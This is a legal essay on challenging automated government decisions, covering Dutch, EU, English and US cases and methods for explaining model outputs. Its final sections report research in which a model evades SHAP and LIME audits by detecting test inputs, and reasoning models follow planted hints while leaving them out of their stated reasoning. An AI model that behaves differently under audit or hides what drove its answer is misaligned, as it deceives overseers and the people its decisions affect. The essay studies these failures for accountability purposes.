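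The rules on fair consultation entitled Eisai to the working model before the institute reached its final view, whereas the humanities plaintiffs got their documents nine months after the cancellations. Earlier access is better because the agency can still correct a mistake without anyone going to court. But a court could distinguish *Eisai* from a benefits case, either because government does not consult claimants about their own cases in this way or because claimants do not have a drug company's economists.

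Its reasoning still helps with learned models, where reading the parameters explains little. An expert who can run the system might change an applicant's address or age to see whether the result changes. This can show that a factor the agency should have ignored affected the result, though it doesn't fully explain how the model works.

### When the state keeps its model to itself

Dutch courts have gone further than English ones in requiring the government to disclose information without being asked. Under a Dutch national programme, software called AERIUS calculated how much nitrogen a farm or building project would deposit on protected nature reserves, and its results helped to determine whether the project needed a permit and could get one. Environmental campaigners challenged permits for farms, and in 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, used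 the case to set a rule on disclosure for automated decisions.

The judges were concerned that such a decision might be a "black box" to the people affected, who could not see what it was based on and would therefore face the government in court on unequal terms. The government therefore had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the software fully, in good time and on its own initiative, so that people could check and dispute them. In 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to automated property valuations for tax. The Council of State struck down the nitrogen programme itself in 2019, but for breaching environmental law, so the disclosure rule remained in force.

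The rule's main advantage is that claimants don't have to know what to ask for. The rule suits AERIUS, which scientists designed around stated assumptions about emissions and weather. It would be harder to apply to a learned model, because people choose the model's training data and objective but not the patterns it finds.

System Risk Indication (SyRI) let Dutch public bodies combine up to 17 categories of personal data, including tax and benefit records, to identify people who might be committing fraud. Civil rights groups and a trade union challenged the legislation behind it and won. The state had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators because people might adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. It had also denied the claimants' allegation that SyRI used self-learning methods.

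The District Court of The Hague ruled in February 2020 that it could not check this denial, because the state had not given it enough verifiable information. It held that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life in article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, but found SyRI too opaque and too hard to verify to strike the fair balance required. The judges noted a risk that the system would reproduce bias against poorer people or those with a migrant background. They did not find that it had done so, and could hardly have tested this without the model. The state did not appeal.

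Disclosing how a fraud model works can help fraudsters evade it. If the model treats very low water use as a sign that nobody lives at an address, a fraudster who knows this can leave a tap running. This is a reason not to publish the indicator, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a judge, since the state could ask to disclose it in confidence.

SyRI's secrecy decided the case against the state because the court applied a proportionality test, which required the state to justify its interference with a right. A claimant who can invoke only irrationality, or rational-basis review in America, has to show that something went wrong, which is harder when the model is secret. The government's failure to disclose a model can therefore help or hurt a claimant, depending on which test the court applies.

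### Trade secrets

Companies usually object to disclosure on a different ground, trade secrecy. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. A supplier's code or scoring formula may well qualify. A supplier that had done nothing wrong could lose business if a rival obtained either one, so courts can't simply dismiss the claim.

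Courts usually compromise by using a confidentiality ring, which lets only named lawyers and experts see the material. Sales expects English courts to borrow this from intellectual property and competition cases when a claimant needs to see commercially sensitive code. Courts have also had to weigh confidentiality against disclosure in public consultations. Dedman and Brasted (2009), in *A model consultation?*, discuss how *Eisai* and a later case brought by the drug company Servier affect that balance.

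A confidentiality ring works quite well when an expert is looking for a coding error or testing for bias, but badly when the problem is a wrong fact about the claimant. Her lawyer may learn that the score rose because the system recorded three changes of address, yet be unable to ask her whether she moved unless the judge allows the lawyer to share that detail with her.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit check rated CK a poor risk. CK asked for meaningful information about the logic behind the rating. The material Dun & Bradstreet supplied suggested, if anything, that CK was creditworthy, and it cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose more.

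The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because CK could not use either. It might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

If a company says that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which must weigh the interests case by case and decide how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret, but the court held that national law could not settle the matter in advance.

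The case was about a private company, but the same regulation binds public bodies. Its duty to explain the logic applies to decisions taken solely by automated means, so it gives less to people assessed by an official with a system's help. After the SCHUFA ruling, these claimants can argue that the official relied so heavily on the score that the score was the decision. An explanation that CK can understand may not be evidence that an expert can test, so a claimant who suspects that the formula is faulty still needs the formula itself.

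Public bodies sometimes say that they cannot disclose how a system works because the supplier never told them, as happened with the Houston teachers' scores. Even if true, this is a weak defence. In *Bridges*, the manufacturer of the facial recognition software had kept details of its training data confidential. The Court of Appeal called this understandable but did not accept it as an excuse for the police's failure to check for bias. A claimant can also ask the court to order the supplier to produce documents. The easiest solution is probably for the agency to insist, when it buys the system, on a contract that lets it show a court how the system works.

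### What to ask for, and what may have gone

An agency is likely to refuse a general demand for "the algorithm" outright, so it is better to request particular items, which differ with the type of system.

| System | What to ask for | What may no longer exist |
|---|---|---|
| Coded rules | The code or specification in force on the day, the data the program used, the history of changes, test results | Old versions and old data that somebody has overwritten |
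| Statistical score | The formula, weights and cut-off, the person's own values, error rates by group, how often officials departed from the score | The past data behind the weights; override figures, if nobody counted |
| Learned model | A saved copy of the version used, the input and threshold, an account of the training data, validation tests, logs, a chance to run it with altered inputs | Versions from before the last retraining; training data that the agency or supplier has deleted |
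| Language model | Every prompt and attached document, any standing instructions, the model version and settings, all the answers, the official's edits | Chats on personal or self-deleting accounts; model versions that the supplier has withdrawn |

Logs and override rates are worth requesting whenever an official signs the decision. If caseworkers rejected the program's advice in only 2 cases out of 1,000, or opened each file for ten seconds, they probably exercised little judgment. Validation tests are also worth requesting, because an agency that has none must admit that it used the system without checking it, and that admission can be more useful than the code.

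The version matters because the supplier may have run several models under the name ChatGPT in a single year, and the product name doesn't establish which one answered. If the supplier has since withdrawn that model, nobody can repeat the test. In the humanities case, the answers survived because Fox had pasted them into a spreadsheet. If he had read them on the screen and typed only his own list, the plaintiffs might have had only his recollection to rely on.

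Ordinary software loses evidence too, as the New Zealand ministry's system did when it overwrote Allan Yorston's conviction dates. Data-protection law also bars agencies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, so an agency may properly have deleted a rejected applicant's data before she finds a lawyer. Her first letter should therefore ask the agency and its supplier to preserve everything on the list.

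Courts can punish the destruction of evidence, but the American rules make this difficult. McDonald had set messages on Signal, a private messaging app, to delete automatically within days, and Fox and Cavanaugh had also used the app. The plaintiffs asked for sanctions. Under the federal rules, a judge may repair the damage only if the loss harmed the other side, and may presume that the missing messages were unfavourable only if someone meant to keep them out of the case. McMahon criticised the officials' record-keeping but found neither harm nor intent. The plaintiffs had not needed the messages because they had already won on the remaining emails, spreadsheets and testimony. A claimant with less evidence would have to show how the deleted messages would have helped, and McMahon said that speculation is not enough.

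## Testing notice and the chance to contest a score

The humanities grant holders learned how officials had used ChatGPT only because they sued. Procedural due process can give Americans similar information much earlier, because it guarantees them notice, usually before they lose anything. If the state relies on a score, the person affected needs to be able to check it.

### The Mathews test

The right applies only if a person stands to lose life, liberty or property. American courts count as property a benefit she already receives, or a job that her employer can end only for good cause. If she has such an interest, the next issue is how much procedure the state owes her. The Supreme Court had held in 1970 that welfare recipients must get a hearing before their payments stop. George Eldridge, whose Social Security disability benefits had ended, asked for the same. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*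 (1976) the court weighed three factors:

1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

Eldridge lost because the justices thought that disability decisions rested mostly on written medical reports, and because the agency already let recipients see its evidence, reply in writing and have a full hearing later. So even when the justices allowed the government to postpone the hearing, they assumed that the person could see what the agency had relied on.

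When an agency uses a score, the private interest is usually obvious, such as a teacher's job or the hours of care that keep someone out of an institution. Courts assess the risk of error across cases in general, so a claimant can point to a high error rate without proving that her own score is wrong, which helps if she has never seen the formula. The third factor depends on what she asks for. An agency can disclose an existing formula cheaply, but giving thousands of people a hearing with expert witnesses would be very expensive. Cases are harder when a private company owns the formula.

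### How Houston scored its teachers

From the 2011–12 school year, Houston's school district judged its teachers partly by their students' progress in standardised tests. Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal at first and 30% by 2014–15. Where it had enough test data, the district measured progress with the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a statistical model licensed from the software company SAS. The teachers' union and individual teachers sued in 2014, and Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge in Texas, described the system in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017).

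EVAAS scored each teacher by comparing the average growth in their students' test results with the state average for the same grade or course. SAS then divided the score by its standard error, which measures how far the score might be off by chance, and the resulting index determined the teacher's rating.

| Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above average growth |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
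| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a contract. It set the cutoff for "ineffective" at −2.00, aimed to remove at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and assessed principals partly on whether the district met this goal. The share of these teachers who left rose only from about 20% in 2011–12 to 25% in 2013–14, far short of the goal. But the district sent some teachers letters saying that the board had accepted a recommendation to dismiss them for poor scores, and it approved severance packages for dozens more.

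The district argued that the teachers had to show an actual loss. The 12 whom the union identified had all resigned, retired or moved to other posts before any dismissal hearing. Smith held that a realistic threat to their jobs was enough, because the teachers wanted an order against the use of the scores rather than damages. Teachers who had lost only a bonus might have failed on this issue. Smith noted that a Tennessee judge had found no property interest in bonuses that depended on similar scores.

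### How a small error could change a rating

Suppose a teacher has a score of −3.00 with a standard error of 1.51. Her index is −3.00 ÷ 1.51, or −1.99, which rates her "below". If the standard error were 1.49, her index would be −2.01 and she would be rated "well below", in the group the district wanted to remove, even though her students' measured progress would be the same. The teachers' expert, Rothstein, said there was no meaningful difference between −1.99 and −2.01.

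A small correction to the score has the same effect. With a standard error of 1.49, raising the score from −3.00 to −2.98 brings the index to exactly −2.00 and returns it to the "below" band. A few wrongly recorded test results might account for a difference that small.

Errors in other students' results could also make a teacher's score wrong. When teachers asked why the district could not recalculate a score that contained a mistake, it replied that it would have to rerun the analysis for every teacher and pay for it again, and that this could change everyone else's reports. Smith found it troubling that the district put cost before accuracy, but he was more concerned about what he called the system's "house-of-cards fragility". A teacher could not be sure that her score was right without the data behind every other teacher's score.

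The Houston school district also did not audit the scores or hire anyone to do so, and SAS kept its code secret even from the district. Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores from this information. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, although he had seen far more of the code than any teacher would.

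### The destroyed drug samples

The teachers already had generous formal hearing rights. Texas law let a teacher facing dismissal bring a representative, hear the evidence, cross-examine witnesses and present her own case. Federal courts in the region also required her employer to explain the reason for dismissal in enough detail for her to show any error. The teachers argued that these rights were inadequate if they could not check the score, and relied on an appeal about drug tests.

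In 1980 two air traffic controllers in Fort Worth, James Banks and Harold Faulkner, gave urine samples to their employer, the Federal Aviation Administration. A private laboratory reported traces of cocaine, and the agency dismissed both men. When their lawyer asked for the samples to test them independently, the laboratory had already disposed of them with the agency's permission. The record contained no other evidence of drug use.

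In *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), the agency said that the controllers could cross-examine the laboratory's director instead of testing the samples. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind judges in Texas, thought this a poor substitute because the director would be a hostile witness. It held that due process entitled the controllers to test the samples themselves, excluded the laboratory's results, and overturned the decision upholding the dismissals. It also rejected the excuse that a private company had held the samples, because an agency that meant to rely on them should have made sure the company kept them.

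Smith agreed with the teachers that *Banks* applied to their scores. He thought their case was in one respect stronger than the one in *Banks*, because drug testing was routine and widely accepted while EVAAS used a new and disputed method to measure something intangible. The district objected that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to replicate a score "down to the last decimal point". Smith replied that a hundredth of a point could decide a rating. The district also called the score just one factor, which a hearing officer could consider or not, much as the Wisconsin court had treated the risk score in *State v. Loomis*. Smith did not believe a hearing officer could freely ignore low scores, given the district's policy of removing teachers who had them.

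The district argued that teachers could not use the Constitution to put SAS out of business by exposing its code. Smith accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but held that they did not allow the district to violate its employees' rights. If a public body bases dismissals on a secret algorithm that nobody can properly challenge, the remedy is to strike down the policy without forcing disclosure of the algorithm. This avoids arguments about confidentiality rings, but a teacher who has already lost her job may never learn whether her score was right.

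A later drug-testing case, *Grimsrud v. Department of Transportation* (2018), suggests how an agency could comply. Another federal appeals court distinguished *Banks* because the laboratory had kept the employee's specimen and he had used a procedure for further testing. The nearest equivalent for software would be a saved copy of the program and its data that an independent expert could run.

### A preliminary ruling and a settlement

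The Houston ruling is narrow. The district had asked for summary judgment, a ruling in its favour without a trial. At that stage a judge must read the evidence in the other side's favour, and Smith refused the request only on the teachers' procedural due process claim. He dismissed their other claims, which were that the scores had no rational connection with effective teaching, that the system was unconstitutionally vague, and that it denied them equal protection. The case never went to trial, and one trial court's ruling does not bind other judges.

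The parties settled in October 2017. Education Week reported that the district would pay $237,000 in legal fees and stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores to dismiss teachers. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The American Federation of Teachers, a national union, wrote in *Federal Suit Settlement* that the promise applies as long as a teacher cannot independently test or challenge her score. The district can therefore still use scores that teachers can test, but the local union's president said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

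### Idaho's unexplained budgets

The leading benefits case began before Houston's and is still unfinished. Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho live outside institutions. In July 2011 the state changed the formula for each person's annual budget, and many budgets fell. According to Midpage (2015), a digest of the appeal, the notices gave the new amount but not the reason for the decrease. The ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint* alleged cuts of up to 42% and said that the state regarded its method as secret.

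The calculation was simple. An assessor visited, filled in a six-page form about the person's needs and entered the answers in a program, which started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. One woman's calculation started at $24,476.75. The program subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made $30,167.94 before the other adjustments. She could not tell from the total alone whether an assessor had ticked the wrong box or the state had changed the amount for an answer, but she or a helper could have found out from the itemised sum.

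Idaho argued that calculating a lower budget did not take anyone's property, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). A federal appeals court disagreed and held that the notice had to explain why the budget had fallen. The trial judge, Lynn Winmill, had already blocked the cuts, and he rejected three versions of the notice in all. The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014) quotes his objection that one version listed several factors that might have affected a person's budget without identifying which ones had. The third version let an assessor tick a box saying she had "verified" a change without explaining how.

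In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Winmill applied the Mathews test to the appeals as well. Officials could raise a budget only for "health and safety", a phrase nobody had defined, and they gave no reasons when they refused. An official admitted she knew of nothing the department did to ensure that a person without family, a guardian or a willing volunteer could appeal. The department also barred the assessors' scoring booklet from hearings because a publisher owned the copyright.

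Winmill weighed the publisher's fear of lost sales against the risk of error. Assessors copied scores from page to page by hand, a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, and nobody could prove a mistake in a booklet that the department kept out of the hearing. He thought a protective order and disclosure of only the relevant pages would largely protect the publisher. Unlike Smith, he required disclosure, perhaps because people appealing their budgets needed particular pages rather than a company's entire code.

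He also held that the formula itself violated due process because it was unreliable. The department had started with 3,512 people's records, but so many contained errors or gaps that its software could use only 733. One of the unusable records showed a budget of $24 million. Officials estimated that the formula gave too little to 10% to 15% of the roughly 3,600 participants, or 360 to 540 people, but the department had never checked the actual number. When staff still reconsidered budgets, they had increased 62% of them.

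Winmill ordered the department to produce four plans within 90 days: to give people access to the booklet, to make sure that everyone who appealed had a competent helper, to define "health and safety", and to improve the formula and test it regularly. That June, a *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) gave participants the right to inspect and copy the budget method.

The department agreed in a settlement to build a new system, with a target of two years. It chose a different assessment, whose publisher would not let participants see the manual. The ACLU of Idaho reports that a magistrate judge called a complete ban on access "antithetical to principles of due process". The publisher then refused to work with Idaho, so the state had to start again.

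In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025), Winmill held the department in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline, mainly because it had delayed the new system without asking the court. He didn't blame it for choosing a secret assessment, since the group that reviewed the options had included the participants' lawyers and apparently nobody had foreseen the problem. He wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise such settlements. The department was still selecting an assessment in September 2025, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). Until the new system is ready, each person keeps the highest budget they have had since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. That protects people who were already in the programme, but the state has still not produced a fair formula more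 than 13 years after the participants sued.

### Arkansas's unannounced rule

The Arkansas case had similar facts but a different legal basis. Bradley Ledgerwood has cerebral palsy and needs help with eating, dressing and moving. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) reports that Medicaid paid for his parents to provide 56 hours of care a week, based on a nurse's assessment. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) to sort people into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours.

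Seven people sued after the switch cut their hours by an average of 43%, enough to reduce 56 hours to about 32 (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2017). The effects included going without food and remaining in soiled clothes (Midpage, 2017). Arkansas said that the old system had invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions and that the new one was more objective, but recipients replied that there was little evidence of this (*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*).

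State law required the department to notify the public of a new rule before adopting it, but its notice did not mention that RUGs would replace the nurses' judgment. The claimants therefore did not have to use the Mathews test or prove that any calculation was wrong. In February 2017 Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily stopped the department from reassessing the seven claimants and cutting their hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November and ruled that the claimants did not have to go through the department's own appeals before suing. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, Griffen barred the department in May 2018 from using RUGs to allocate hours anywhere in the state until it had properly adopted the rule.

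The department got around this within days by proposing an emergency rule. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reported that a legislative council approved the rule the same week. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that finding in April 2019. The chief justice dissented, writing that the department appeared to have "circumvented" the order, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The department did have a practical difficulty, because a federal official had told it that it could not go back to letting nurses use their discretion.

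Arkansas later adopted another assessment system, and this time the people affected brought a due process claim. Three people who had been receiving 30 to 33 hours of care a week lost some or all of it, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit Court* (2022). The federal appeals court let them sue officials over inadequate notices and appeals. Legal Aid of Arkansas announced that the state settled in 2023 for $460,000 and agreed to change its procedures.

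The public-notice claim stopped the formula's use statewide, at least formally, and the judge did not have to understand the formula to rule on the claim. But an agency can fix inadequate notice by announcing the same formula properly. After years of litigation, Idaho's claimants won an explanation for each person, which is a more lasting remedy.

A defective notice may also be harder to challenge after the benefit has ended. In August 2025 the appeals court that had allowed the Arkansas claim rejected Gillian Filyaw's claim that Nebraska had violated due process in its notice ending her Medicaid coverage. ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim* explains that the judges saw no continuing violation, so the state's constitutional immunity barred the relief she wanted. Her petition to the US Supreme Court, *Filyaw v. Corsi* (2026), argues that six other federal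 appeals courts disagree with this view and only one agrees. Where the stricter view applies, it is probably safer to sue before the benefit stops.

### A correct score may still measure the wrong thing

Smith called a Houston score accurate if properly working software had calculated it from the right data using SAS's own method. He treated whether the score measured good teaching as a separate question, and the teachers lost on it because rational-basis review lets governments use imprecise measures.

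Suppose SAS had disclosed everything and a teacher's expert had confirmed her index of −2.01. She would have had the chance to test her score, as *Banks* guarantees. If many of her students were still learning English, she could also tell the hearing officer that, since the plaintiffs said teachers of such students were at risk of lower scores. But procedural due process would not require the officer to agree or the district to change the model.

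The Arkansas algorithm had both kinds of fault. An article reproduced by the AI Incident Database describes an assessor who recorded that a man with two amputations had no mobility problem. Someone who could see the completed form could correct that mistake. But the claimants' lawyer also discovered that the calculation did not account for whether a person had cerebral palsy or diabetes, so repeating it correctly would not have helped Ledgerwood.

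Winmill's ruling against the Idaho formula is a partial exception, since he treated unreliability as a breach of due process in itself. But the evidence was unusually strong. The department wanted budgets that met people's needs, and its own staff admitted that hundreds did not. He also left it to the parties to resolve the experts' dispute about how to repair the formula. A judge may be less willing to go that far if an agency has kept no such figures or says that its score was meant only as a rough guide.

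A state court in New Mexico suspended all consequences of the state's teacher scores until the state could prove that the system was reliable, valid and fair, according to Amrein-Beardsley in *New Mexico's Motion for Summary Judgment, Following Houston's Precedent-Setting Ruling*. Amrein-Beardsley, an education researcher, had been an expert witness for the Houston teachers. The trial on that question was postponed repeatedly, and in the meantime the state could not use the scores against anyone.

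## Judging whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A claimant who overcomes the problems of notice and disclosure may still receive a letter whose reasons had little to do with the result. Courts have long faced this problem with human officials, and their rules about invented or late reasons are the starting point for reviewing decisions made by software.

### Why courts want reasons

English law imposes no general duty to give reasons for an administrative decision, but a statute may require them, and so may judges where fairness demands it. The leading case is *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Doody*, decided by the House of Lords in 1993. Four men serving life sentences for murder wanted to know how the Home Secretary had fixed the number of years each must serve as punishment. They could work out the figures, mostly from the dates of their first parole reviews,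 but nobody had explained them.

Lord Mustill held that the Home Secretary must tell each prisoner what term the judges had recommended and give reasons for departing from it. He said of the existing procedure, "The distant oracle has spoken, and that is that." He thought it unfair to deny these men information that all other prisoners received. He also argued that a prisoner who knows only the facts of his crime and the length of his term has virtually no means of discovering whether the decision went wrong in a way a court could correct.

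The practical argument applies equally to someone who knows only her benefit claim and her score, but it assumes that the stated reasons are true. A false reason that sounds lawful can hide a mistake better than giving no reason would, because the claimant stops looking for the mistake.

It is easier for a court to deal with an authority that gives no reasons than to judge whether stated reasons are the real ones. In *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, De Bellis compares how eleven legal systems would treat a taxpayer who receives a demand for extra tax and a fraud penalty, with no explanation except that an algorithm produced them. In Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and probably Britain, the taxpayer would win because the authority gave no reasons. In Germany, the tax demand could fail for lack of evidence.

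### Reasons that arrive late

A post hoc reason is a justification produced after a decision, and it may not be what caused the decision. In *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov* (1995), a man who had moved from Greece applied for emergency housing. The council asked people in Greece to corroborate his account, got no reply and turned him down. After he sued, an officer swore that the true reason was that the applicant had accommodation available in Greece. The Court of Appeal would not let the council replace its original reason with this one. Local Government Lawyer, a news site, quotes the test from that case, under which a court may admit later evidence to clarify the reasons or, exceptionally, to correct or add to them.

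The same site describes a planning case in which a council approved 25 houses although its policy allowed about 12. The council's official reasons got the policy wrong. The trial judge believed the council's evidence that everybody on the committee had known the policy and known that the scheme broke it. The Court of Appeal applied the rule, disregarded this evidence and held the council to its official record. English judges may therefore hold a public body to reasons that its own members say were not the real ones.

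Sales explains that even an honest official may rationalise a decision after the fact when answering a legal challenge, and he thinks judges should be just as wary when software made the decision. Judges have been more flexible where the public body gave no reasons at the time, sometimes accepting an explanation from later letters. Sales would extend some of that flexibility to automated systems, since making them produce reasons at the time of the decision could slow them down. But he wants judges to examine a late explanation closely if the responsible official cannot personally say why the system reached its result.

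American courts have a similar rule. Since *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), they have upheld an agency's action only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court also rejected a reason given at the time of the decision. The Commerce Secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. The Court was able to find this reason contrived because officials' emails and memos showed that he had wanted the question from early on and had then looked for another department to request it.

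### A cause without a reason

A caseworker who refuses a claim usually has a reason, even if she never writes it down. A learned model produces its output through a long chain of arithmetic, and no step in it amounts to "because the claimant did not report her earnings". If the refusal letter gives such a reason, a person or another program must have supplied it separately. On a strict view, every explanation of a learned model is therefore post hoc, even an honest one. A court would learn nothing about the decision if it excluded all such explanations, but admitting them all would let the agency pick whichever looked most lawful.

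The Dutch judges in the SyRI case recognized part of this difficulty. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, quotes a passage they took from an official advisory opinion. According to that passage, a program may predict the outcome of lawsuits fairly accurately without considering their merits, so it cannot support its predictions as the law requires. Someone using a self-learning system does not know why it has found a connection, so an authority that relies even partly on such a system cannot properly justify its decision.

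A court needs a faithful explanation, one that names the factors that actually produced the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

A woman applies for housing benefit. A machine-learning model gives every application a risk score from 0 to 100, and the agency refuses those that score 60 or more. Suppose, for simplicity, that the score depends only on whether the applicant has irregular earnings and whether she has recently moved house.

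| Applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| Regular earnings, no recent move | 20 |
| Regular earnings, recent move | 30 |
| Irregular earnings, no recent move | 40 |
| Irregular earnings, recent move (the claimant) | 70 |

The two facts add more together than separately. If moving house should not affect entitlement, anyone with this table could see the problem at once, but a real model may have hundreds of inputs, and nobody could print every combination.

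### Sharing out the points

Feature attribution gives each fact a share of the score. A common method, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts with a comparison applicant, here the one who scores 20, and divides the other 50 points among the facts. It adds the facts in every possible order and averages each one's contribution.

- The move adds 10 points if it comes first (20 to 30) and 30 if it comes second (40 to 70), an average of 20.
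- Irregular earnings add 20 points if they come first (20 to 40) and 40 if they come second (30 to 70), an average of 30.

The letter could truthfully state that her earnings added 30 points and her move 20. She would probably conclude that her earnings were the main problem and that she would have scored 50 without the move, when in fact she would have scored 40.

The shares also depend on which applicant she is compared with. If most applicants in her town have irregular earnings, the agency could reasonably compare her with the applicant who scores 40. The move then accounts for all 30 remaining points and her earnings for none. Both calculations are correct, and the agency chooses which to use. With 20 yes-or-no facts there are more than a million combinations, so the software often has to estimate the shares from a sample of them.

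Another method, LIME, creates altered copies of her application, runs them through the model and fits a simple points formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble hers. If it weighted all four applicants in the table equally, the best-fitting formula would start at 15 and add 20 for the move and 30 for irregular earnings. Her score would then be 65, but the model gave her 70. If LIME left out the applicant with neither fact, the formula would add 30 and 40 instead. LIME therefore explains a simpler substitute for the model, and its settings can change the explanation.

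*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) showed that a dishonest developer could exploit these methods. Slack and colleagues built a program that predicted reoffending from race alone. Both methods test a model on artificial cases, so the researchers added a detector that recognised such cases and switched the program to a harmless rule. The explanations then tended to attribute the predictions to an irrelevant factor, while the program still judged real people by race. The attack targeted particular versions of the methods, but it gives a judge good reason to ask who ran the explanation software and on what data.

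### The change that would have reversed the result

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the facts that would have altered the decision. Software searches for the smallest such change by varying the inputs and rerunning the model. The claimant has two such explanations. If she had not moved, she would have scored 40, and if her earnings had been regular, she would have scored 30. Either change would have got her the benefit.

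Both statements are true, and an agency that expects a challenge can include the statement about earnings in its letter and omit the one about the move. The letter would be accurate, but she would not know that an improper factor had cost her the money.

Counterfactuals are still probably the most useful of these explanations to a court, because judges already ask whether a factor made a difference. When an agency has taken something irrelevant into account, an English judge must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without it. A drop from 70 to 40 settles whether the factor made a difference. The EU judges in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* also thought that an explanation of this kind might be enough. Claimants are much better protected if they, and not only the agency, can choose which facts to change.

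Even then, she would not learn why the model links moving to risk. Perhaps past investigators concentrated on people in short-term lets and so found more fraud there. Changing one fact while keeping the rest the same can also be unrealistic. If she had not moved, her rent would have been different too, so the model's output for an otherwise identical applicant may not apply to anyone who could exist.

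### Reasoning that a language model writes

Now suppose the agency stops using the score and an official gives the woman's file to a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. The file includes a note from the fraud team recommending refusal. The model compares her payslips, writes that she earned between £310 and £940 a month, concludes that she has not shown her income to be below the limit, and recommends refusal. Its output does not mention the move or the note.

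Most people would find this more convincing than a list of points. To check it, an expert could delete the fraud team's note and run the file again. If the model now recommends payment, the note affected the result and the written reasoning left it out. The expert could then restore the note and delete the move. Each version needs several runs because the model's answer can vary between them. A reader could not have found the omission from the text alone, or told from ChatGPT's one-line rationales what had made it classify the humanities grants as it did.

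The risk is greater if the agency keeps the original risk model and uses the language model only to write the letter. The language model then has the file and the score of 70 but no access to the risk model, so its explanation of why she scored so high can only be a guess. That guess will probably be a reason that caseworkers often write.

### How often the reasoning leaves out what mattered

Researchers measure faithfulness with the same kind of comparison. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the answer changes, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that earlier language models could follow such hints without mentioning them. Some hoped that reasoning models would disclose more, because they produce much longer written reasoning.

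*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. Five of the hints added text, and these switched a model's answer to the wrong one 10,276 times. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge the hints more often.

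| What the hint said | Answers it switched | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

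The reasoning most often left out the hints that most resemble the contents of a benefits file. An earlier refusal is like the model's supposed previous answer, and a note from the fraud team is like the professor's opinion.

Results also depend on what counts as acknowledgement. Young used a second method that accepted any reasoning containing certain keywords and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of language models. For the professor hint, this method gave an acknowledgement rate of 97.3% instead of 53.9%. The reasoning usually mentioned the professor but often did not present the professor's opinion as a basis for the answer. This difference should matter to a court because an official can also mention a factor in a letter without admitting it was decisive.

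The reasoning and the final answer differed even more. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suspects that the models suppress what they have recognised, though some of the gap may arise because answers to multiple-choice questions are short. Either way, a claimant who obtains only the final answer may miss the most informative part of the record.

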